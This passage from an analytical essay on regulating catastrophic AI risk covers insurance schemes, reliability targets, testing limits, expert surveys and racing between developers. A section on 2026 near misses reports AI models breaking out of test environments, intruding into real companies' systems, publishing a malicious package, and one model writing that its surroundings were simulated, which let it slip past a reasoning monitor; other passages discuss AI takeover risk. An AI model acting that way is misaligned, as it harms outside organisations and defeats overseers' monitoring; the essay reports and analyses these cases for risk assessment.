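A developer has little reason to insure against damages that it could never pay, so the largest risks will stay uninsured unless the law requires coverage. Weil would require frontier developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers judge their safety. Several American bills would instead have developers hire licensed auditors, but a developer can choose a lenient one. An insurer has a reason to be strict because it has to pay the claims. It could also reassess the developer before a major change, such as a new training run or the public release of a model's files, and charge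 more for systems that are hard to evaluate.

Requiring insurance would help most with small developers. If a company with $1 billion of assets could cause $20 billion of harm, its private reliability target is 20 times too lax. If it has to buy $20 billion of cover, at a premium that reflects its safeguards, it pays for the whole expected loss each year and has reason to meet the public target.

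Compulsory cover would hardly change the amount at stake for the largest developers, because they could already pay $20 billion themselves. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sees other benefits. A developer may neglect safety research because its rivals would also benefit from the results, but a single insurer covering the whole industry would gain from every accident the research prevented. He recommends requiring cover only for catastrophic risks, preferably from a single specialised insurer owned by the developers it covers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

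Insurance can also make developers less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes failed to prevent this and have underpriced risks to win customers.

Even a careful insurer has no reason to charge for harm beyond what it could pay. With $20 billion of cover against a $16 trillion catastrophe, the premium reflects only 1/800 of the loss. Weil concedes that insurers could not pay for such harms in full, but argues that the same precautions work against both small and large harms. Better protection against theft of a model's files, for example, reduces the risk of ordinary fraud as well as of catastrophe. This is plausible for cheap precautions, but an expensive one may reduce insured losses by less than it costs the developer, even if the reduction in catastrophic risk would easily justify the cost.

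### The Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957 and since amended, sets out who pays for accidents at American nuclear plants. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of harm from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The industry pays its share after the event, so an accident at one reactor means a bill for the owners of all the others.

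The best argument for copying this system is that it brought private insurers into a market with no record of accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says the system made insurers confident enough to accept more risk than they otherwise would, while keeping plant owners accountable. The government has also made a modest profit from it.

The private layers total about $13.5 billion, however, less than a thousandth of what Covid-19 cost the United States. A government that covers all losses above such a limit protects victims, but it doesn't make the developer more careful unless it also charges for the risk. The nuclear scheme did charge, but Trout notes that it based the fee on each plant's maximum power output, so an owner could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant but not by running one more safely. An AI version would also need to define an accident, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded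 Law* (2026) expects disputes over which AI incidents would qualify for cover.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) presents a proposal to extend the second layer by making all frontier developers jointly pay for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay alone. If there were five developers worth $1 trillion each, victims could collect up to $5 trillion. A careless developer could still lose only its own $1 trillion, so its private target would not change, but the other four would have a reason to supervise it. If all five supervised one another perfectly, they would act like a single company with $5 trillion to lose, and their target for extinction would still be 16,000 times laxer than the public one.

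### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout's 2024 proposal avoids the limit on assets by charging developers before any harm occurs. Any company training a model above a certain size would have to join a government insurance programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on experts' estimates of how likely various disasters were and a government agency's estimates of how much harm each would do. The government would spend the money on public purposes, including safety research that developers helped to choose.

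To see how strong this incentive could be, suppose the fee equals the yearly probability of extinction multiplied by $8 × 10¹⁶. At the public target of about 4 in a billion, the developer would pay about $300 million a year. A developer that could lose only its own $1 trillion would choose a risk of 3 in 10,000. At that risk, the fee would be $24 trillion a year, so the developer would have to make the system far safer or not build it.

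Trout accepts that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. For that risk, the programme is in effect a tax on danger, which would work as an incentive even though nobody could collect on the policy. He argues that governments already act as unpaid insurers for smaller disasters, because they can't credibly promise to leave victims without help, and that charging for this protection would be an improvement.

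The weak point is the estimate of probability, because if experts put the risk ten times too low, the fee will also be ten times too low. Trout proposes surveying them with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gives higher rewards for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, each expert then does best by answering honestly if most of the others do. Developers would take part because they know their own systems, and the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if it works perfectly, the experts' honest estimates could still be wrong.

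### The public target without insurance

The public target does not depend on whether anyone can buy insurance. H includes uncompensated losses, so P* = γK/H gives the same answer whether the developer, an insurer, the government or the victims pay. Missing insurance can make the target slightly stricter, though, because people suffer more from losses they have to bear alone. In Kind's study of Dutch floods, for example, assuming less government compensation raised the material part of H by about 31%. Limited assets loosen the private target by far more than this. For a developer worth $1 trillion facing a $16 trillion loss, the private target is 16 times too lax.

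The reason insurers refuse a risk matters to a regulator. If they refuse only because the largest claim would bankrupt them, the regulator can calculate the public target but can't expect developers to meet it voluntarily. Building codes deal with the same problem. An owner whose only asset is one office block can't pay for all the deaths its collapse would cause, but the code requires her building to be as strong as a wealthy owner's. If insurers refuse because nobody can estimate how often the harm will happen, the regulator also lacks the estimate it needs to tell whether a developer has met the target.

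## Setting a target without failure records

An office block built to a target failure probability of 1 in 100,000 a year would stand for 100,000 years on average before it collapsed, so nobody can check the target by watching the building. Engineers calculate the failure probability instead, and they trust the calculation because it agrees reasonably well with long experience of other buildings. There is no comparable experience with frontier AI, so a regulator would have to judge from weaker evidence whether a developer had met a target.

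### Calculated and observed failures

The JCSS targets apply to structures "as designed (not as built)" and exclude human error, so the real collapse rate can be higher than the target even if every designer meets it.

The calculated probability is still useful because engineers can calibrate it. They calculate β for buildings designed under rules that have worked well for decades. A new design with the same β, calculated by the same method, should be about as safe as the old ones, because any error in the method affects both. JCSS describes its targets as compatible with calibration studies and statistical observations.

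A regulator can't calibrate an AI target in this way. It also couldn't safely leave out human error. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computers because someone had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. A target that covered only the models and safeguards as designed would not have counted those break-ins.

### How long a test would have to run

A long test can partly replace a failure record. If a system has a yearly failure probability of p, its chance of running for n years without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance falls to about 5% once p × n reaches 3, so n years without a failure give 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. Showing that a risk is below 1 in a million a year therefore takes three million years of operation without a failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 300 years.

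Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system allowed a 1-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take more than a million years to appear on average if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

They also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the faults they find and fix. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

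In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their 1993 paper, which reached much the same conclusion. They wrote it in response to a limit of one failure in a billion hours for some aircraft equipment, the kind of rule that Koessler and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI. They thought the certifiers knew that nobody could prove compliance and had settled for another method that was not good enough. Some requirements have since become stricter. The protection system of a nuclear reactor planned for Britain may fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier.

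Computers are now fast enough to simulate very long tests, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that this has extended the limits of what testing can show. With simulated tests, the main doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the procedure for spotting wrong answers works.

AI developers can also test quickly, but their systems have many more chances to fail. If a developer runs 500 million test sessions without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 6 in a billion per session. If customers then start a billion sessions a year, the rate could still be as high as six catastrophes a year. Showing that the risk is below 1 in a million a year would take 3 × 10¹⁵ test sessions without a catastrophe.

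The bound of 3/n also assumes that p stays constant. Butler and Finelli point out that a system whose failure probability varies over time needs even more testing, because testers have to estimate the probability separately for each period. AI developers retrain their models and connect them to new tools, and customers find new uses for them. After each change, someone has to either restart the count of failure-free years at zero or argue that the change did not affect safety. That argument may be reasonable, but the safety claim then relies on it rather than on the statistics.

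Ten thousand copies of a model may not even count as 10,000 separate tests. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to borrowing failure rates from hardware safety, where parts fail at random and at rates engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, and only a change to the design removes their cause. Butler and Finelli argued that aircraft software still fails at random because the outside world supplies its inputs at random, even though its faults don't change. This argument is much weaker for AI because some users look for inputs that cause failure, and someone who finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard can use it on every copy at once.

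A shorter test can support a strict claim only if the tester already had good reason to believe the claim. For a steel beam, that reason comes from well-established mechanics and a simple design, whereas for an AI model the tester must rely on whatever argument the developer can make.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any argument for a very low risk may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

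P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the first of these probabilities, the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in a billion a year, but a regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and that, if it is, the risk is 1% a year. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000 a year. That is 100,000 times the calculated risk, so reducing the calculated risk further would barely change the total.

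A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a mistake could kill someone. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

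Ord and colleagues point out that a risk analysis can go wrong in its calculation, in its model of the particular case, or in the general theory behind that model. The Dutch dike analysis had an error in its model, which left out the ground beneath the dikes.

When the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, extra uncertainty is mainly a reason to worry that the true risk is higher, since it can be lower by at most 1 in a billion but higher by far more. Extra uncertainty could just as well mean that the true risk is lower if the calculated risk is moderate.

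A second argument helps if it does not share the first one's mistakes. The collider physicists had both a theoretical case and evidence from cosmic rays. If each independent argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% when all of them are, the risk from flawed arguments is 1 in a million with two arguments, and it takes four to get below 1 in a billion. Four arguments for the safety of one AI model would probably share some assumptions, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

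The possibility of error also affects the cost-benefit calculation. In the earlier example of extinction, with an H of $8 × 10¹⁶ and a K of $10 billion, the target was about 4 in a billion. If the possibility of error adds a fixed risk of 1 in 10,000, the developer should still spend the same amount on the safeguards in its argument, because each outlay removes the same amount of calculated risk as before. But the remaining expected loss, as a lump sum, rises from $10 billion to more than $100 trillion. The developer should therefore be willing to spend far more on finding flaws and on safeguards that would work even if its main argument failed. If it can't reduce this part of the risk, it has to decide whether to build the system at all.

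### Two responses to large uncertainty

Building codes and AI safety advocates seem to give opposite advice about uncertainty. If loads or strengths vary by more than about 40%, as earthquake loads often do, JCSS recommends accepting a lower reliability target because a high one would cost too much. If they vary by less than 10%, it recommends a higher one.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the ratio of strength to load follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a designer wants to cut the failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the ratio varies by about 10%, typical strength has to rise from 1.45 to 1.53 times the typical load. If it varies by about 50%, typical strength has to rise from 6.4 to 8.4 times the typical load, which takes about 25 times as much extra material. The marginal safety cost K is then about 25 times higher, and so is the allowable failure probability,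 P* = γK/H.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, suggests that until evaluation improves, developers of powerful AI might have to prove that their systems are safe, put them in a stricter safety level even when the estimated risk is below the usual threshold, and release them in stages. The paper's reasons are that expert attackers hired to test a model can miss what real attackers would find, and that nobody knows how far their results apply outside the test.

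The two recommendations concern different kinds of uncertainty. The JCSS rule deals with loads and materials that vary by a known amount, and this variation makes safety expensive. Kasirzadeh is concerned that the risk estimate itself may be wrong. That possibility is a reason for a wider margin even in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation. If an estimate of 1 in a million is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the average risk is about 5 in a million. To meet a target of 1 in a million on average, the developer would need an estimate of about 1 in 5 million.

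An AI company could fairly use the JCSS rule to argue for a laxer target only if it showed that reducing its risks is expensive. Uncertainty about those risks would not be enough. Unlike the owner of a building in an earthquake zone, the company can also delay the hazard, by postponing a release until the risks are better understood. If six months of further study would narrow the uncertainty considerably, the cost of that delay belongs in K.

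### Estimating the risk in steps

When engineers have no record of a whole system failing, they often estimate how its parts could fail and combine the results. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, and the American space programme made it prominent during the Apollo missions. For a nuclear plant, analysts list the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and calculate the probability of each from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other components.

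In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) offer a version of this method for general-purpose AI. Assessors systematically review a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use. They use theory and test results to trace how each hazard might lead to harm in society. They then assign the likelihood and severity of the harm to bands, each typically covering a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

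The bands are broad because an analyst can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way they can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may fail in a new way that nobody included in the diagram.

Multiplying broad probability ranges produces a much wider one. Suppose a catastrophe requires someone to steal a model, use it to design a weapon, and release the weapon. If assessors put the probability of each step between 1% and 10%, the combined probability lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. This range includes 1 in 100,000, so it cannot show compliance with a target at that level. Breaking the estimate into steps can still show which step to work on, and a reader who disagrees with the result can see which assumption to challenge.

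Developers have begun to make such estimates. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, and from loss of control. Outside assessors can improve the estimates if they get enough access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and see private information about how the companies monitor them. Such evidence can help assess a single step, such as whether an AI agent could act without anyone noticing, but it doesn't show how often that step would end in disaster.

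### Asking experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts this question in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards specific to AI, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

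The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. These are the averages for the five risks with the highest expected severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
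| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

The intervals show only how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not how much individual experts disagreed or how close the average is to the truth. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They also warn against combining the 18 risks into a single probability, because the same disaster could count under several of them.

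Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The difference is partly due to the threshold for a catastrophe, which was at least 800 million deaths in one tournament but only one million in the Delphi study. Nobody knows how much of the gap would remain if participants in both had answered the same question.

The Delphi study's severity scale makes its estimates hard to use in a cost calculation. Under MIT FutureTech's published definitions, the top level includes more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state, or a global breakdown of truth and trust. An expert who gave false information a 13% chance of catastrophe may not have been thinking of deaths. The level below ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

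The study also gives no information about K. It suggests that pragmatic safeguards would cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by a little under half, but Saeri and colleagues didn't tell the experts how much the safeguards would cost. They kept the scenario vague deliberately, because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would mean little to the experts but still influence their answers. Two experts may therefore have imagined very different policies.

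*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using estimates of this kind. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger before it exploded in 1986, and they had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is also a choice with consequences, decision makers have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. This is a good reason to consult experts, and a regulator that ignored them would still be making an implicit guess. But the shuttle engineers knew a lot about the parts they were worried about, while experts on AI catastrophe are estimating the behaviour of systems that in some cases do not exist yet.

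### Near misses in 2026

Industries with few disasters often study near misses, which are more common. AI developers had some in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results.

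Anthropic's Claude models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but the connection was open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database of real records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised the target was real. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

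To estimate a probability from such cases, an analyst needs to know how many chances there were for one to happen. The first search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The model broke into outside systems in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that this search had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no others as serious. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, mostly because the second includes many runs in which a break-in was never likely.

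Neither rate describes ordinary use, because the models had instructions to attack something and were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic found in tests that one set of those safeguards would have blocked all three main incidents and another would have blocked two. A third, which monitors a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

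The analyst also needs the probability that a near miss turns into a catastrophe. None of the four incidents did, but the count alone gives a 95% upper bound of 53%, since at that probability there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of four incidents in a row without a catastrophe. The true figure is surely much lower, but people infer this from what the models did and what they could have reached, so the estimate again relies on judgement.

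We can also infer little about the next model from the count, because rates can differ widely between versions. Anthropic rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. One run can be misleading even for a single model. When researchers restarted the internal research model from earlier points in its run, it usually continued the attack that it had originally abandoned.

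Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been told that they were offline. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that the systems were real. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Closing the faulty connection would not have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions. The incidents are good evidence that current models sometimes cross boundaries their developers believed were secure, but much weaker evidence about the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

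### Using a target that nobody can verify

Some safety engineers would give up numerical targets. Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect consider it infeasible to put a probability on design faults, and think that demanding one wastes resources and tempts companies to deceive themselves. These practitioners would rather improve how engineers check systems. Their objection is stronger for AI than it was for aircraft software, because a developer under pressure to release a model can choose among many defensible assumptions, and the final figure may look more scientific than any of them.

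Littlewood and Strigini reply that someone still has to decide which practices are better, which means asking which ones make accidents less frequent. If a probabilistic argument shows little ground for confidence in a system, they count that as a benefit of the method. The authorities can then refuse to allow the system or openly accept a laxer requirement as a political choice about risk. Either is more honest than keeping a strict requirement that nobody can check. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly says developers should state explicitly what they claim about a system's dependability.

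An explicit claim about AI risk should include how confident the developer is. If the developer is 99% sure that the yearly risk is below 1 in a million, the overall risk could still be as high as about 1 in 100, because the claim sets no limit on the risk if the developer is wrong. A regulator could then ask how high the risk would be in that case. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to keep an important role in such claims, because much of the doubt comes from lack of knowledge.

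It is also much easier to show that a system has missed a strict target than that it has met one. Supporting a claim that the chance of failure is 1 in a million per year takes three million failure-free years. But if a failure occurs in the first 1,000 years of combined operation, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a failure that early would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance if the claim were true.

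Rough estimates are sometimes enough to reject a claim before any failure occurs. If a catastrophe means a million deaths at $10 million each, H is $10 trillion. With a discount rate of 3% and a K of $10 billion, the target is 3 in 100,000 a year. The Delphi panel estimated a 12% risk over five years for dangerous capabilities with pragmatic safeguards. That is about 2.5% a year, or more than 800 times the target. Even if the panel overestimated the risk by a factor of 100, the risk would still exceed the target.

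The lowest tournament forecast, a 0.01% chance, leads to the same conclusion. For 800 million deaths, the target is about 4 in 100 million a year. Even if the forecast risk is spread over ten years, it is 1 in 100,000 a year, more than 250 times the target. So people who disagree widely about the risk can still agree that more safety is worth buying at that price.

But the conclusion depends on the other inputs. The Delphi study also counts a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. For that loss, the target is only 3 in 1,000 a year, and the result would reverse if the experts had overestimated the risk tenfold. The conclusion would also change if safety were far more expensive. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, a risk of 2.5% a year would be optimal if each reduction by a factor of e cost about $8 trillion. Schemes that sort thresholds by severity, or that cap a developer's monthly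 risk, depend on estimates with the same weaknesses.

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by setting a target for an event that developers can count. For example, it might require that fewer than 1 in a million test runs end with a model breaking into an outside system. Each new version would need about three million runs in which the model had a realistic opportunity to break in but didn't, about 21 times as many runs as Anthropic examined in its first search. A test that large is possible if the runs take place in a simulated network that the model can't distinguish from a real one. Like the limit for Mars samples, the rule would restrict escapes rather than harm. As with Weil's punitive damages, developers might learn to prevent only the event being counted, so the regulator would have to keep checking that it was still the right event to count.

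## Who pays for safeguards when developers compete

Even a developer that could estimate its risks perfectly would have a reason to fall short of the public target, because safeguards take time as well as money, and rivals can use that time to get ahead. Builders rarely have this problem because the code binds everyone bidding for a contract, and customers can't avoid the code by importing a building from a country with weaker rules.

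### The cost of a lost lead

In the earlier example of a catastrophe that kills a million people, K was $10 billion and the public target P* = γK/H was 3 in 100,000 a year. Suppose each outlay on safety also delays the developer's next model by a few weeks, and the lost lead costs the developer $20 billion in expected profit. Its private K is then $30 billion. If it also counts only a third of H, because the rest of the loss falls on others, its private target is about 3 in 10,000 a year, which allows nine times as much risk as the public one. A developer that couldn't pay full damages would count even less of H.

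The public K should not include the $20 billion, because when one developer loses its lead, most of the profit moves to the developer that gains it. Society loses only the benefits of having better models sooner, unless the lead passes to a more careless developer, in which case the public also bears extra risk. If every developer waits the same few weeks, none loses its lead, so a rule that binds them all makes safety cheaper for each one without any technical progress.

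### Racing with and without a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates both effects for three competing developers. His model starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every scientific field. Each developer uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between research into stronger models and serving customers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. A developer that arrives one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

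If the three developers acted together, delaying another month would lose them 0.25% of the value at stake, because they would receive it a month later. A developer that delays alone also becomes less likely to win that value, which raises its expected loss to 2.75%. It counts only a third of the danger it creates, because its rivals would bear the other two thirds of the industry's loss. In the formula, competition multiplies K by 11 and divides H by 3. A competing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much risk as the three would require if they acted together.

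| Arrangement | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule in the last row, developers almost stop research into stronger models. They devote 0.06% of their computing power to it and make progress mainly because computing power doubles every six months.

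Racing is riskier than the common rule because developers compete for a prize and because they don't count all the danger they create. The share of the gap in risk due to the contest depends on which effect is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, but if developers first start counting all the danger, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other, so removing either one greatly weakens the other. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average share falls to 44%.

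Gan makes clear that these inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on research, and set how strongly speed affects the prize to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong the attraction of the prize must be if developers race this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no strength of attraction would reproduce the assumed race. The 69 months is the best length for the three developers, not for the public, because the model leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm to everyone outside the industry.

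One developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three slows to 0.06% on its own, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Its rivals respond by cutting their own research from 50% to 35% of computing power, though Gan notes that with a smaller prize they might respond to a little restraint by speeding up. The reduction is smaller mostly because two of the three sources of danger remain. Even if the rivals had not reacted, the risk would have fallen to about 61%.

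A reduction of 18 percentage points is a lot for one company to achieve. But in the model, the company's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%, and few shareholders would agree to that.

### A cap of 1% a month

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the American government could limit the existential risk from each developer, for example to 1% a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. A developer that stayed at the limit for a year would have an 11% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and three such developers would together have a 30% chance. The strictest JCSS target for a building is a 1 in a million chance of failure a year, more than 100,000 times lower than one developer's 11%.

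The proposal allows each developer an average risk as high as 1% a month because the alternative could be much worse. In its example, assessors estimate a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed for 18 months, and they think regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three developers at 1% a month would reach a total of 40% after about 17 months. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the average would have to be closer to 0.6% to keep the same total. Because the 1% is an average, the maximum for the most dangerous months would be higher.

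The AI Futures Project calls this limit "enormously high" and notes that the American limit for aircraft failures is far stricter. It adds that developers might find even 1% extremely difficult to meet while AI is changing so rapidly.

The argument is sound if the only choice is between 75% and 40%, but the cap did not come from weighing the cost of safety against the loss. If a takeover counts as the death of everyone, and each life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk in a single month is cost-optimal only if cutting that risk by a factor of e (about 2.7) would cost $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. Growiec and Prettner's central estimate of the acceptable total risk from advanced AI was 0.28%, which three developers at the cap would reach in about three days.

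The cap of 1% a month is the level of risk a country might achieve while it fears being overtaken, so calling it acceptable would be a mistake. People take a building's compliance with its code to mean that it is safe enough to enter, but a developer that met the cap would comply with the law while running a 1 in 9 chance each year of an irreversible disaster.

The comparison also leaves out a pause, which would be safer. AI Futures Project believes the American government could order one with little preparation, and that China would then take about a year to catch up. During that year, the cap should be compared with a pause as well as with unregulated racing. A government that still preferred the cap could present it as an emergency limit and set a date for tightening it. The proposal instead allows the United States to adjust the limit in response to China, lowering it if China regulated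 its own developers or raising it if China accelerated.

The limit applies to each developer separately, so it also does not limit the total risk. A fourth developer at the limit would raise the total yearly risk from 30% to 38%.

### Limiting both risk and delay

A government worried about a foreign rival may want to promise both that risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall more than a year behind. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan works out when a government can keep both promises. This depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which is K measured in time instead of money.

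Gan's scenario sets a ceiling on risk of close to 1% a month. Without safety research, the most advanced model would carry about 57 times that risk. If a developer put all of its computing power into safety, the risk would halve every 2.9 months and reach the ceiling in about 17 months. The developer has at most 30 months, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus a year of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay, even if the developer spent all 30 months on safety.

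The developer also needs time and computing power to build the model, so Gan proposes doing the safety research first. Since computing power doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late can follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. This plan works as long as safety research is at least 21% more productive than the minimum that any plan requires. At that level of productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the plan of this type with the smallest loss begins with 7.5 months of safety research, and customers lose 4.1%.

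Nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator would have to make both promises without knowing whether it could keep them. Building codes avoid the conflict by fixing the failure probability and letting construction take as long as necessary. An AI regulator that sets both a ceiling and a deadline should decide in advance which one it will relax if it cannot meet both, since a ceiling that can be relaxed is not absolute.

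### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to hold back a model with a high level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Under the framework, it would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

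This clause dates from 2025 and may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on rules for training in late September.

The clause relies on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline, such as the rival systems already available. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each have half the market. The yearly risk of a catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000 if the careful one served everybody and 1 in 1,000 if the careless one did, so the current risk is 5.5 in 10,000. The careful developer now adds a safeguard that halves its own risk but makes its model slower to use. If a tenth of the market moves to its rival, the total risk rises to 6.2 in 10,000. A shift of 3% of the market would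 be enough to cancel the safeguard's benefit.

The concern about shifting the market is serious, but it applies most strongly to misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack will choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. It applies much less to a model that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and a rival's weaker safeguards would not have made the break-in less harmful. Each developer that trains such a model adds a separate source of danger, as in Gan's race.

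Critics of the marginal approach worry that the total risk can only go up. Suppose a release passes the test if it adds no more than a tenth to the existing risk. Ten releases could then multiply the risk by 2.6, and twenty-five could multiply it by almost 11, even though each one passed. Measuring each increase against a fixed baseline slows this growth, since ten releases could then at most double the risk, but it still sets no maximum.

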